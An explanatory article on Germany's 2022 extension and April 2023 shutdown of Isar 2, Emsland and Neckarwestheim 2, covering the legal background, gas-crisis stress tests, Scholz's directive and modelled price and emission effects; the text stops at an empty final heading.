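# Germany's last three nuclear reactors: the 2022 extension, the April 2023 shutdown and the restart dispute

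## The phase-out law and the gas shortage of 2022

Germany ended its use of nuclear power on 15 April 2023, when the reactors Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 stopped producing electricity. A 2011 law had set their shutdown for 31 December 2022. Then Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and cut off its gas deliveries to Germany over the following months. After a long argument within Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition, the government postponed the shutdown by fifteen weeks and did not extend it again. A committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, investigated the decisions from July 2024 to February 2025, and disputes over possible restarts continued into 2026. The postponement and its short length had much to do with how the law worked and what the operators had already done to comply with it.

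### From quotas to closing dates

In June 2001 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities on how much electricity each nuclear plant could still generate, counted from the start of 2000. A plant's closing date therefore depended on how fast it used up its quota. According to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste, the quota came to about 32 years of operation per plant. Parliament wrote the agreement into the Atomic Energy Act, the law on reactor licensing, in April 2002. In 2010 a coalition of Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP gave reactors built before 1980 eight more years and newer ones fourteen, according to *A guide* by the trade outlet World Nuclear News.

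That extension lasted only months. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended the seven oldest reactors (an eighth was already off the grid), and in June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The eight idle reactors never restarted, and the amended Act set staggered closing dates for the other nine. The electricity quotas stayed in the law, but a plant now had to close on its date even if it had quota left.

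Brokdorf, Grohnde and Gundremmingen C reached theirs on 31 December 2021, which took some 4,200 megawatts (MW) off the grid. Three pressurised water reactors of a common design, the Konvoi series, remained:

| Reactor | Operator | State | In service since | Net capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar 2 | PreussenElektra (E.ON) | Bavaria | 1988 | 1,410 MW |
| Emsland | RWE | Lower Saxony | 1988 | 1,335 MW |
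| Neckarwestheim 2 | EnBW | Baden-Württemberg | 1989 | 1,310 MW |

The three reactors together produced about 30 terawatt hours (TWh) in an average year, roughly 5 percent of German electricity, according to BMWK/BMUV's *Prüfung des Weiterbetriebs von Atomkraftwerken aufgrund des Ukraine-Kriegs* (2022). In this review note of 7 March 2022, the economy ministry (BMWK) and the environment ministry (BMUV) advised against an extension.

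### An automatic end, and a licence that continues

Under Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, the last three reactors' right to generate electricity was to expire at the end of 31 December 2022, without any authority having to order a shutdown. No minister could extend the deadline. Delaying the phase-out required a majority in the Bundestag before the year ended.

The operating licence is separate and has no end date. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) explained the difference in November 2022 in *Rechtliche Einzelfragen zum Weiterbetrieb der AKWs Isar 2, Emsland und Neckarwestheim 2*. The Act bars authorities from putting a time limit on a reactor licence, because the lawmakers who drafted it reasoned that nobody would invest so much money on a temporary permit. When the entitlement lapses, the rest of the licence stays in force, and the plant is in the same position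 as during a maintenance outage. The Act does oblige the owner to decommission and dismantle the plant, but this requires a further licence from the state authorities, and the owner can withdraw the application until they decide.

The research service concluded that parliament could extend the entitlement of the three running reactors without a new licence. Raetzke (2022), in *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke*, a legal opinion for the Bavarian government, went further and argued that the existing licence of Gundremmingen C, which had already closed, would also suffice if lawmakers restored its entitlement. The environment ministry rejected this in a June 2022 paper (BMUV, 2022), arguing that the entitlement is the core of a reactor's licence and that what remains of the licence after the entitlement expires has no real importance.

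This dispute had no practical effect on Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 while they were running, since even according to the review note they would need no new licence. It mattered for reactors past their shutdown date. If the two ministries were right, a law reviving such a reactor would amount to a new licence, and the reactor would have to meet the safety standard for a newly built one, which the ministries considered impossible to reach by retrofitting. From 16 April 2023, the dispute also applied to the last three reactors.

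### What the operators had wound down

On 9 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, environment ministry officials briefed their new minister, Steffi Lemke of the Greens, on whether the reactors could run past the end of the year. In their memo, BMUV's *Abschaltung der letzten Atomkraftwerke Ende des Jahres 2022* (2022), they wrote that the operators had planned around the closing date, had stocked no fuel for use after 2022 and no longer had supply contracts. Manufacturers have to match new fuel assemblies to the core they will go into, and the officials estimated a lead time of at least 18 months. By that estimate, fuel ordered on the day of the invasion would have arrived in late August 2023 at the earliest, after the winter that people were worried about.

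The operators had planned staffing around the phase-out schedule and signed partial-retirement agreements with employees. Training replacement reactor operators and shift supervisors takes several years. All three companies had applied for decommissioning licences and begun to seek contractors for the largest dismantling jobs. They had also signed a contract with the federal government and accepted compensation for electricity that the 2011 law kept them from producing.

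Because the memo predates the war, it is better evidence on the condition of the plants than most of what people wrote in the following weeks. But it only lists obstacles and does not examine how far money or urgency might shorten the delays.

One obstacle was a missing periodic safety review, which German operators must carry out every ten years. GRS, a technical safety organisation for nuclear plants, distinguishes this review from routine testing in *Fixed-term extension of operation*. Routine tests check that components work. For example, staff test the emergency diesel generators in turn, one each week. In the periodic review, the operator assesses the whole plant, including its recent operating experience and actual condition, against current rules and the current state of science and technology to find out where it could be made safer.

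The three reactors had their last such review at the end of 2009, so the next was due on 31 December 2019. The Act waives the review for a plant that will close within three years of the due date, a period that ended on 31 December 2022. The environment ministry officials wrote that the operators had used this exemption. According to the committee of inquiry's final report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (2025), the duty instead fell away because the law had fixed the end of production. Either way, an extension of even a day removed the basis for the waiver, and parliament then had to require a review that normally takes years or write a new exemption into the Act.

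### Running on the fuel that was left

Without new fuel, the only remaining option was stretch-out operation, which means running a reactor past its planned end on the fuel already in the core. The share of fissile uranium in the fuel falls over an operating cycle until the core can no longer sustain full power, a point called the natural end of the cycle. Operators can then keep the reactor running by gradually lowering the temperature of the cooling water and the plant's output. Cooler water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which keeps the chain reaction going with less fissile material. Operators routinely use this technique in the weeks before refuelling.

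In March 2022 the two ministries expected stretch-out operation to last at most about 80 days. GRS puts the loss of power at up to 0.5 percent per day, and at the maximum rate a reactor would end an 80-day run at around 60 percent of its capacity. Whether stretch-out operation adds electricity or only shifts it from one season to another depends on how much power the plant produces beforehand.

A nearly spent core is also hard to restart. The federal government noted in its *Entwurf eines Neunzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2022), the bill that later extended operation, that if Isar 2 shut down at the end of 2022, its operator could not restart it on the same core. This would be a problem if politicians wanted to hold the plant in reserve.

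### The course of the gas crisis

Natural gas met 26 percent of Germany's primary energy demand in 2020, mostly as heat for homes and industry, according to *Die Bedeutung russischer Gasimporte*, a paper from the German Economic Institute (IW). According to the economy ministry's July 2022 progress report, *Dritter Fortschrittsbericht Energiesicherheit*, Russia had supplied an average of 55 percent of Germany's gas over the years. It delivered 46 billion cubic metres in 2021.

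In March 2022 Russia announced that it would accept only roubles for its gas, which breached the supply contracts. The G7 countries refused on 28 March, and Russia threatened to stop deliveries. On 30 March the economy ministry under Robert Habeck, also of the Greens, declared the first of three levels in its gas emergency plan. According to *Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action announces early warning level* (2022), this level requires reliable information that supply may deteriorate badly. The ministry convened a crisis team and asked the public to save gas, although there was still enough.

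On 14 June, the Russian supplier Gazprom cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its pipeline under the Baltic Sea, to 40 percent. On 23 June the ministry moved to the second stage, the alert level, which applies when a disruption has happened but the market can still cope. Storage sites were 58 percent full, and BMWK (2022) warned that if the flow stayed at 40 percent, Germany would almost certainly need further measures to fill them to 90 percent by November. The network regulator would ration gas only at the third level, the emergency level, and households and hospitals would be the last to face cuts, as DW reported in *Germany enters phase 2 of emergency gas plan*.

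Nord Stream 1 was still running well below capacity when it came back from annual maintenance in July, and BMWK (2022) saw no technical reason for this. The regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2023), reported that the pipeline had carried about 1.7 TWh of gas a day until mid-June. The flow then dropped by 60 percent, later by 80 percent, and stopped at the beginning of September. The wholesale price peaked at €315.90 per megawatt hour at the end of August, around four times its level before the war. Russia's share of German gas imports fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2022.

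The same figures show that Germany came through the autumn better than most people had feared in June. It passed less gas on to its neighbours, so it kept slightly more than in 2021 (948 TWh against 902), and consumption was 14 percent below the average of the previous four years. By 13 November the storage sites were full. Ministers did not know this when they had to decide about the reactors in the summer, and a cold winter could still have emptied the stores.

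### From gas to electricity

Gas-fired plants supplied about 15 percent of Germany's public electricity generation in 2021, but their effect on prices is larger than that share suggests. On the spot market, power stations run in order of their running costs, and the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. The government wrote in its October bill that gas plants set that price in 2022, so expensive gas made electricity in general expensive. Gas use in power stations also affects heating, because gas they don't burn can go to boilers.

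In June, the government responded to the gas shortage by allowing reserve coal plants back onto the market to take over from gas plants, with up to 10 gigawatts of capacity available in a critical situation. Gas-fired generation fell by about 14 percent over the year, according to the *Monitoring Report 2023 online* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator.

Reactors could replace only some of Germany's gas use. A regional supplier's overview, *Aktuelle Informationen zur Energieversorgung* (2022), puts that use at about 1,000 TWh a year: 42 percent for heating buildings, 35 percent for industry, 8 percent for district heating and 15 percent for power generation. Nuclear power could not replace the gas burned in household boilers or factory furnaces. Many gas power plants also heat towns and have to run in cold weather. Even where gas plants supply only electricity, power from a reactor often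 displaces coal instead, because coal plants are running too. The ministries stressed this in March, writing that gas plants without heat customers almost never ran. That seems overstated given the regulator's 14 percent, although its figure also includes plants that supply heat.

Later in the year the grid operators estimated the effect in their second stress test, a simulation of the coming winter. In the middle of three scenarios, stretch-out operation of all three reactors produced about 5 TWh of electricity and saved 0.9 TWh of gas-fired generation in Germany and 1.5 TWh in neighbouring countries. Less than a fifth of the reactors' output therefore replaced German gas power, and just under half replaced gas power in Germany and its neighbours combined. If a gas plant turns about half its fuel into electricity, the German saving comes to roughly 2 TWh of gas, or 0.2 percent of the country's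 annual consumption.

The better argument for the reactors concerned electricity itself, and it grew stronger over the summer because of France. In autumn 2021 inspectors had found stress corrosion, a form of cracking, in safety injection pipes of French reactors. The state-controlled operator EDF shut down one reactor after another for checks and repairs, on top of delayed maintenance. According to the French grid operator, RTE (2023), average reactor availability was only 54 percent in 2022, against 73 percent in 2015–2019, and the reactors produced 279 TWh, the least since 1988. Only 30 of the 56 were operating on 1 November, according to World Nuclear News's *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages*. RTE's *In 2022, the power system proved resilient* puts the year's output about 30 percent below the average of the past two decades. The gap was around 120 TWh, or four times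 what the three German reactors produced in a normal year. France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980.

The German government now expected its neighbour to need help in the winter, and EU law obliges member states to support each other in an electricity crisis. More power was also crossing the German grid to other countries. The north-south transmission lines were already too weak, and wind power in the south had expanded too slowly. Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, both in the south, were therefore valuable out of proportion to their share of national output.

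Coal, the main substitute for gas, was also hard to supply. About half the hard coal that Germany burned had come from Russia, and under EU sanctions the last deliveries on old contracts had to end by 10 August. Replacement coal had to reach many power stations by barge, and a long drought had left the rivers too low for normal shipping. On 14 July the economy ministry announced, based on a first stress test, that the grid would run securely through the winter. Within days it ordered a second test because of the drought, the low rivers and the French reactors that were offline, according to the Bundestag report.

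## Stress tests, the chancellor's directive and the last winter of operation

In June 2022 the government still planned to close all three reactors on 31 December, as the economy and environment ministries had recommended in their March review note. On 22 June the head of the chancellery, Wolfgang Schmidt, told his staff to check whether the ministries' arguments were sound. On 30 June the weekly *Die Zeit* published a sharp critique of Habeck's case against an extension, and Scholz ordered his own check. A day later a letter arrived from Bavaria's economy minister, who wanted Isar 2 and the already closed Gundremmingen C to run until the end of the winter.

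Two of the ministries' arguments proved wrong that summer. The ministries had claimed that stretch-out operation would only shift electricity generation from summer to winter, but all three cores had enough usable fuel for extra output. Habeck had also believed that a periodic safety review would keep a reactor off the grid for months, until he learned from the *Zeit* article that operators normally carry it out while the plant is running.

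This account comes from the Social Democrats' chapter of the Bundestag inquiry report. Each parliamentary group wrote its own findings, and the Social Democrats had an interest in presenting their chancellor's office as the careful party. They write that the economy ministry commissioned a second stress test because Schmidt found its note of 13 July inadequate. But by their own dates, the ministry asked the grid operators for new calculations on 12 July, the day before the note. His objection to the note therefore cannot have prompted that request, though the chancellery's earlier questions may have.

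### The first stress test

The German transmission system operators had done the calculations for the first test between March and May, when the ministry mainly wanted to know how much gas the power stations could save. According to the operators' *Sonderanalyse Winter 2022/23* (2022), they set the gas price at €200 per megawatt hour and reduced French nuclear capacity by 10 gigawatts (GW). They assumed that the German reactors would close on schedule and that power stations would get all the fuel they needed, even without Russian imports.

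Under these assumptions, Germany had enough electricity in every hour. The high price cut gas use in Europe's power stations by 9 percent, and the return of 9 GW of coal plants cut it by another 2 percentage points. The savings were small because gas plants that also ran for other purposes, such as supplying heat or industrial steam, outnumbered those that only generated electricity by ten to one.

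The grid operators did not examine what an extension would have changed. They also assumed full fuel supplies and so did not test a gas shortage, which made the result of limited use by July. The economy ministry's electricity department advised against publishing it, arguing that the assumptions were too easy to attack. The network regulator wanted it published and expected little from a new round of calculations. The ministry published the result and also went ahead with the new round.

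### The second stress test

From mid-July to early September, the grid operators modelled three scenarios for a difficult winter. In all three, gas cost €300 per megawatt hour, Poland exported no electricity and a million households plugged in extra fan heaters. Other assumptions became harsher from one scenario to the next. The operators then ran the middle scenario again with all three reactors in stretch-out operation.

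They checked whether power stations and imports could meet demand in every hour, and whether the lines could carry the electricity to where people needed it. On a windy winter day, northern Germany produces more power than the lines can carry south. Grid operators then order northern plants to produce less and southern plants to produce more, which is called redispatch. If the south has too few plants that can increase output, operators need help from plants in countries such as Austria, Switzerland or Italy.

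The figures below come from the German transmission system operators' *Abschlussbericht Sonderanalysen Winter 2022/2023* (2022) and their English summary, *Extraordinary analyses winter 2022/2023* (2022).

| | + | ++ | ++ with reactors | +++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear capacity, at most | 45 GW | 45 GW | 45 GW | 40 GW |
| Coal capacity lost to low rivers | 2 GW | 3 GW | 3 GW | 3.75 GW |
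| Gas availability, southern Germany and Austria | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| German grid reserve plants available | 75% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Hours of shortfall in Germany | 0 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 3–12 |
| Electricity missing in Germany | 0 | 0.7–1.0 GWh | 0–0.2 GWh | 17–53 GWh |
| Redispatch needed abroad, beyond Austria's contracted share | 4.3 GW | 5.1 GW | 4.6 GW | 8.6 GW |

In the middle scenario, the reactors almost eliminated Germany's already small shortfall. Across the wider European region in the model, the hours of shortfall fell only from 18 to 17.

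The three reactors could supply about 3 GW in January but reduced the need for foreign redispatch by only 0.5 GW. A reactor displaces other plants on the market, so each gigawatt it supplies doesn't relieve a grid bottleneck by a full gigawatt. Emsland is also in the north, where there was already too much power on windy days.

The 0.5 GW is the difference between the need in the worst hour without the reactors (5.1 GW) and in the worst hour with them (4.6 GW), which were different hours. In the hour that was worst without them, the reactors cut the need by 1.2 GW, to 3.9 GW. The 0.5 GW figure is the right one for planning reserves, because the grid has to hold in every hour, but it understates how much the reactors could help in a particular hour.

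The grid operators based the stress test on the weather of a single year, 2012, which had a severe cold spell in February, and warned that one year is not very representative. They had proposed simulating many weather years and plant failures to get probabilities. According to the Social Democrats, the ministry declined partly because this would take longer and partly because probabilities are hard to explain in politics. In the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des zweiten Stresstests* (2022), a government reply to the opposition CDU/CSU, the ministry told parliament that the test's purpose was to examine a worst case with a very low probability.

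An official from the economy ministry told the committee of inquiry that the test's assumptions were "worst-worst-worst-case" scenarios, but the CDU/CSU thought some of them were optimistic. It pointed out that 32 of France's 56 reactors were out of operation at the time, while even the harshest scenario assumed that almost two thirds of French nuclear capacity would be available.

### Two readings of the same numbers

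The German transmission system operators urged the government to use every available means of increasing generation and transmission capacity. Their list included running more current through power lines in cool or windy weather, paying large customers to reduce demand, making binding agreements with neighbouring countries and bringing back coal plants. It also included the reactors, as "a further building block" for managing critical situations. In a paper of 31 August, they had called stretch-out operation "an important building block". If everything else failed, they would have to restrict exports or temporarily cut off large consumers.

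When the results came out on 5 September, BMWK (2022) stressed that the reactors would save very little gas and reduce foreign redispatch by only 0.5 GW. It considered a crisis lasting some hours very unlikely and the other measures more important. The grid operators' case rested mainly on the extra capacity that all three plants provided for meeting demand, whereas the ministry concentrated on bottlenecks in the south. Officials at the ministry and the regulator acknowledged that the calculations could support either conclusion and that politicians had to weigh the two.

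### The deployment reserve

Habeck announced his plan the same day. All three reactors would end regular operation on 31 December, but Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 would stay available until mid-April as a deployment reserve. The government would use them only if other measures seemed insufficient. The regulator would monitor the situation and recommend their use, after which the government would issue an ordinance that the Bundestag could challenge. The responsible nuclear supervisory authority would also have to allow the plants to resume generation.

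Habeck left Emsland out because he was concerned with the southern grid. For the north, BMWK preferred oil-fired power stations on ships, which it considered less risky. The Belgian company Exmar had offered up to three such ships, with as much as 450 megawatts each. This choice made sense for redispatch, but Emsland would also have helped to meet demand, which was the grid operators' main reason for including it.

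The Social Democrats write that Habeck had the idea of a reserve in mid-August, before he knew the results of the stress test. Leading Greens discussed it on 30 August. They expected stretch-out operation to be rejected by their members of parliament, who feared that a short extension would lead to a long one. With a reserve, Habeck could say that the reactors were closing on time.

His first version would have started the reactors when demand peaked and stopped them afterwards. Two members of the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the environment ministry, warned against this, and the plan became a single decision to run the plants until April. Environment ministry officials still preferred stretch-out operation because operators had experience with it. Economy ministry officials called a reserve without stretch-out operation the worst and most expensive option, since the state would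 pay for standby and might get no electricity.

The operators objected too. On 1 September Guido Knott, head of PreussenElektra, had texted the economy ministry that Isar 2 would not be available for a cold reserve. Habeck included it anyway. On 6 September Knott wrote again that the plan was technically unworkable and a nuclear plant was not an emergency generator. The ministry replied that he had misunderstood and that nobody intended to switch the plants on and off. But Isar 2 could not restart on its old core, so the reserve could work there only if the government decided before the end of the year. EnBW was more accommodating in its *Proposal on reserve operation of nuclear power plants* (2022), but it asked for a legal framework as soon as possible. RWE considered suing to have Emsland included but decided against it.

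On 27 September Habeck presented an agreement with PreussenElektra and EnBW on the two southern plants. The companies would earn money from selling the electricity if the government called on the plants, and the state would reimburse the cost of keeping them ready if it did not. According to BMWK (2022), the French grid operator expected 45 GW of nuclear capacity for only two weeks in January and 40 GW by the end of February, the levels in the two harsher scenarios. Habeck said that on these figures he would keep both reactors on the grid in the first quarter of 2023. The reserve now differed little from an ordinary extension except in the date of the decision.

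### The coalition conflict

The Greens would accept running the two southern reactors until April, but they opposed extending Emsland's operation or using new fuel. A party congress confirmed this position in mid-October. Finance Minister Christian Lindner and his FDP wanted to keep all three reactors running until 2024 and bring back two of the plants that had closed at the end of 2021.

The economy ministry circulated a draft law for the reserve on 30 September. According to the Bundestag report, the operators were "speechless" because the draft did not provide for the contract that was to guarantee their costs. Lindner's ministry argued that the stress test had already shown a need for the reactors, so there was no reason to wait for another assessment by the regulator. It also objected that a reserve would waste usable fuel and expose taxpayers to unnecessary costs.

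On 4 October the finance ministry agreed to the draft because of the urgency, but on conditions the Greens could not accept. The ministry wanted parliament to add a longer extension and to let the government restart closed reactors by ordinance. The cabinet did not hold the vote planned for 5 October. Lower Saxony, where the Emsland reactor stands, was also about to elect its parliament. The CDU/CSU later quoted Habeck as saying that the election had caused further delay, and the government avoided the question when the CDU/CSU asked it to confirm this.

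The operators needed a decision in October to prepare their plants. On 13 October Scholz held a conference call with Habeck, Lindner and representatives of the three companies. He concluded that dismantling at the closed plants had gone too far for a restart to make sense. Buying new fuel would have meant running the remaining reactors for at least five more years, which the companies did not want. On 16 October he met the two ministers alone. They still could not agree, and he told them he might decide the matter himself.

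### The directive of 17 October

The next day Scholz wrote to Habeck, Lindner and Lemke that the government would create the legal basis for Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 and Emsland to generate power beyond 31 December "until 15 April 2023 at the latest". He based his decision on section 1 of the government's rules of procedure, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Germany's Scholz decides on continued operation of reactors* (2022). The underlying authority is the directive power in Article 65 of the constitution, which lets the chancellor set policy guidelines that bind ministers.

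Scholz told the ministers to submit proposals to the cabinet promptly. He also asked for an ambitious energy efficiency law and legislation to carry out an agreement to end coal power in North Rhine-Westphalia by 2030. New gas plants that could later burn hydrogen were to accompany the coal exit, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German chancellor decides runtime extension for all remaining nuclear plants* (2022). The directive therefore gave the Greens some climate measures along with the decision on Emsland.

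Chancellors rarely use their power to issue directives openly. Ministers run their own departments, and coalition parties usually negotiate a compromise because a chancellor who overrules a partner risks losing its votes. The CDU/CSU noted that this was apparently the first time Scholz had invoked the power. The directive bound only the ministers. The extension also required a change in the law, which the Bundestag could have refused.

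Scholz was probably not forcing a decision on two unwilling ministers. On 16 October Habeck's state secretary, Patrick Graichen, had advised him to move directly to stretch-out operation if the coalition agreed, because this would simplify the law and end the argument over costs. Habeck later testified that Lindner had said something like "you have to force me", and Scholz recalled reading Habeck's gestures as a similar invitation. Lindner told the committee that the written order had helped the government explain its position after the Green party congress. Whoever asked for it, the order allowed both ministers to accept a compromise they had not agreed to.

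Habeck said he could live with the decision, and Lindner welcomed it. The Green co-leader Ricarda Lang still considered Emsland unnecessary. Klaus Müller, the regulator's president, called the directive "a clever compromise". Officials there had dreaded having to decide whether to activate the reserve.

### The 19th amendment to the Atomic Energy Act

The cabinet approved the bill on 19 October. The Bundestag passed it on 11 November by 375 votes to 216, with 70 abstentions, and it took effect on 9 December, about three weeks before the reactors would have had to stop. It replaced a single paragraph of the Atomic Energy Act:

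- The three reactors' entitlement to produce power would expire at the end of 15 April 2023, whether or not they had used up their electricity quotas.
- The operators could use only fuel assemblies already at each plant. The Bundesregierung, the federal government, reasoned that this would create no additional highly radioactive waste.
- The duty to carry out a periodic safety review would not apply to them. The supervisory authorities kept all their other powers.

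The last exemption raised a problem because EU law also requires the review. According to the Social Democrats' chapter, the European Commission accepted an extension without a new review on condition that it lasted only three and a half months. The fuel rule also limited the extension, because all three reactors would have nearly used up the fuel in their cores by April. Running them through another winter would have required a new law, new fuel and a safety review. Such a review normally takes two to three years, although the plants could have operated while it was under way.

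### The last winter

Each reactor needed some work before or during the extension. The operators' plans in the Bundesregierung's *Verlängerung der Laufzeit der Kernkraftwerke* (2022) and the October bill were as follows:

| Reactor | Planned interruption | Expected operation in 2023 | Expected output in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar 2 | One week by late October 2022, to repair leaking valves | From 95% of capacity down to 50%, until early March | 2 TWh |
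| Emsland | Two weeks from late January, to rearrange the fuel | Gradually falling output until 15 April | 1.7 TWh |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | Two to three weeks from 31 December, to rearrange the fuel | From 70% of capacity down to 55%, until 15 April | 1.7 TWh |

The expected total of 5.4 TWh was close to the 5 TWh in the stress test. The three reactors actually produced about 6.7 TWh in 2023, and Isar 2 ran about six weeks longer than planned.

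Germany did not run short of electricity that winter. In April 2023 the environmental organisations .ausgestrahlt and Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2023) argued that Scholz's decision had therefore been unnecessary. The Social Democrats considered the extension necessary to secure supply under all circumstances, even though they found that supply had never been at risk. The absence of a shortage cannot prove either side right, because the government had kept the reactors running as a precaution against a shortfall it had thought very unlikely from the start.

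As the closing date approached, FDP politicians asked the government to keep the plants in reserve instead of letting the operators dismantle them. The Greens and the chancellor kept to the date. Public opinion had shifted against the closure, and in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that April, 59 percent of respondents said it was wrong and 34 percent said it was right. Emsland left the grid at 22:37 on 15 April. Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 followed shortly before midnight.

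## Effects of the closure and attempts at a restart, 2023 to 2026

The three reactors supplied an average of 2.7 GW between January 2023 and their shutdown on 15 April. The effect of this supply is hard to measure because prices, gas use and emissions that winter depended much more on mild weather, falling gas prices and the recovery of France's reactors. The committee of inquiry heard experts on the question on 28 November 2024. Bettzüge, Kienscherf and Namockel (2024) told the committee in *Energiewirtschaftliche Aspekte der Entscheidungsalternativen zum Primärenergiemix nach dem 24. Februar 2022* that they knew of no econometric study of the extension's actual effects. The available estimates come from modelling the power system with and without the reactors.

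### The fifteen extra weeks

*Verschiebung des Kernenergieausstiegs in Deutschland* (Glynos and Scharf, 2024), from the Technical University of Dresden, models the extension with market data from the period. The model finds the cheapest way to meet hourly demand in 17 countries with the power stations and cross-border capacity available. Glynos and Scharf ran it once with the reactors' reported availability and once as if all three had closed at the end of 2022. The first run reproduced the actual average German price of €113.73 per megawatt hour (MWh) and came within €1.19 of the Austrian average.

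They calculated that the extension cut gas-fired generation by 2.9 TWh across Europe, including 1.6 TWh in Germany, almost 10 percent of the country's gas-fired total. Coal-fired generation fell by 3.6 TWh, nearly all of it in Germany. So about a quarter of the reactors' 6.7 TWh replaced German gas power, slightly more than the grid operators had expected in the second stress test. Over half replaced coal power.

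According to a short version of the study by Glynos, the drop in the average German price was almost €9 per MWh, or about 7 percent. German consumers gained €576 million and electricity producers lost €339 million, for a net benefit of about €240 million.

In a harder winter, with the weather of 2012 that the grid operators had used in the stress test, the gas saving would have risen to 4.2 TWh across Europe. But gas-fired generation would also have been about 20 TWh higher in that weather, several times what the reactors could save. The French reactors also had a larger effect than the German ones. Bettzüge and colleagues cite November 2022 calculations by their Cologne institute, in which closing the German reactors on schedule raised gas-fired generation in the EU by about 2 percent, while better availability of French reactors cut the power sector's gas demand by 10 percent.

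At typical emission rates, the coal and gas that the reactors displaced would have released roughly 4 to 5 million tonnes of CO2. Europe's total emissions may not have fallen by that much, because power stations in the EU need an allowance for each tonne they emit, and allowances that German plants don't use can go to other emitters unless the EU cancels them. The EU cancels some through its market stability reserve, which takes surplus allowances off the market, but it is hard to tell how many of these cancellations the extension caused. In their verdict for the inquiry, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen cited the reserve in arguing that the extension had saved hardly any CO2.

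### Prices after the shutdown

German nuclear plants generated 34.7 TWh in 2022 and nothing in 2024, according to Bantle (2024) of the utilities' association BDEW. The average wholesale price of electricity fell from €235 per MWh in 2022 to €95 in 2023, mainly because the price of gas fell from €124 to €41. This fall doesn't show whether electricity prices would have dropped further with the reactors still running, though opponents of nuclear power often point to it.

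In *Analyse der Effekte des Atomausstiegs auf die deutschen Großhandelsstrompreise 2023*, written for the Halle Institute for Economic Research, Schult (2024) estimated how the shutdown affected wholesale electricity prices. He ranked German power stations by running cost and identified the most expensive one needed to meet demand, with and without the three reactors. That plant's running cost averaged €113 per MWh without the reactors and €110 with them. Actual prices were lower than both figures, probably because cheaper imports displaced some German plants, so Schult used a regression to translate costs into prices. He estimated that keeping the reactors running would have lowered the price by €1 to €7 per MWh, or 1 to 8 percent. The difference would have been around €20 in the last week of October, though the error ranges of the two cases overlap on most days that month.

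One of his inputs looks wrong. He puts the running cost of an average gas plant at about €50 per MWh of electricity when gas costs €42 per MWh, but a plant that converts half its fuel's energy into electricity would need €84 of gas for each MWh it generates. The regression against real prices may correct part of this error, but the range is best treated as rough.

Grimm (2024) reported larger effects to the inquiry in *Stellungnahme im Rahmen des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode*. The results came from a model that she and four colleagues had published in October 2022. They assumed that the reactors would have new fuel and a completed safety review by early 2024 and then run for several years. In the model, running the reactors lowered the 2024 electricity price by 12 percent in the optimistic scenario and 8.5 percent in the pessimistic one. When they varied single assumptions,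 the effect ranged from about 5 to 13.5 percent. The effect for 2027 was much smaller, and they warned that additional inflexible plants could hinder wind and solar power.

Schult and Grimm both cite a 2022 estimate by Mier of the ifo Institute, who expected an extension to lower prices by 4 percent in 2023 and 2 percent in 2024. Mier assumed that companies would respond by building fewer wind and solar plants, which offsets some of the benefit.

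| Estimate | Case | Gas price per MWh | Fall in German wholesale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glynos and Scharf | Extension, January to April 2023 | Actual | About 7% |
| Schult | Operation after 15 April 2023 | Actual, €41 on average in 2023 | 1–8% |
| Mier | Longer extension | Forecast | 4% in 2023, 2% in 2024 |
| Grimm | Multi-year extension, effect in 2024 | €120 or €180, assumed | 8–12% |

Grimm's scenarios used gas prices three to four times the 2023 average, and she told the inquiry that conditions had turned out better than anyone could have expected in 2022. Schult's result is therefore the better guide to what the closure cost in 2023, while Grimm's shows what the government could reasonably have expected when it decided.

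At the same hearing, Kemfert (2024), in *Beitrag zum 2. Untersuchungsausschuss der 20. Wahlperiode*, reported that studies conducted after the exit had found no significant effects on the power system. An effect at the low end of Schult's range would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price swings, so the two findings are closer than they seem. The Social Democrats (SPD) went further in March 2026, arguing that a return to nuclear power would not make electricity cheaper, because the most expensive plant sets the price, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's committee report *Kernenergie als umweltfreundliche und saubere Energie anerkennen* (2026). This argument overlooks that extra reactors can push the most expensive plant out of the market in some hours. The effect is modest, but it appears in every model in the table.

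### Imports, reliability and emissions

The far-right AfD, which wants the reactors back in operation, has emphasized Germany's electricity imports. In June 2023 it told the environment committee of the Deutscher Bundestag that Germany had imported 3.5 TWh more than it exported in May, according to the committee's report. The last three reactors produced about 2.9 TWh a month in 2022, too little to close that gap on their own. Germany also imports when foreign power is cheaper than its own, and Schult's figures suggest that this kept prices down after the closure. By May 2026 Germany was a net exporter again, according to the Greens in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Expertenkommission zur Prüfung der Wiederinbetriebnahme abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke* (2026).

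The Greens also argue that supply has remained reliable. In a 2025 debate summarised in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Moratorium für den Rückbau abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke* (2025), they said the average customer was without power for 12.8 minutes in 2023, compared with 21.5 minutes in 2006, when nuclear plants supplied 26 percent of German electricity. However, most such outages start with faults in local networks, so the comparison is little help in judging whether Germany has enough power stations.

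German greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 20 million tonnes, or 3 percent, in 2024, to 656 million tonnes, according to Agora Energiewende's *Die Energiewende in Deutschland* (2025). In Grimm's model, keeping the reactors would have saved the same amount each year, enough to double the 2024 reduction. The true figure is probably lower, since gas was much cheaper than the model assumed and the reactors would have displaced less coal. Still, the closure appears to have had a larger effect on emissions than on prices.

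### How far dismantling has gone

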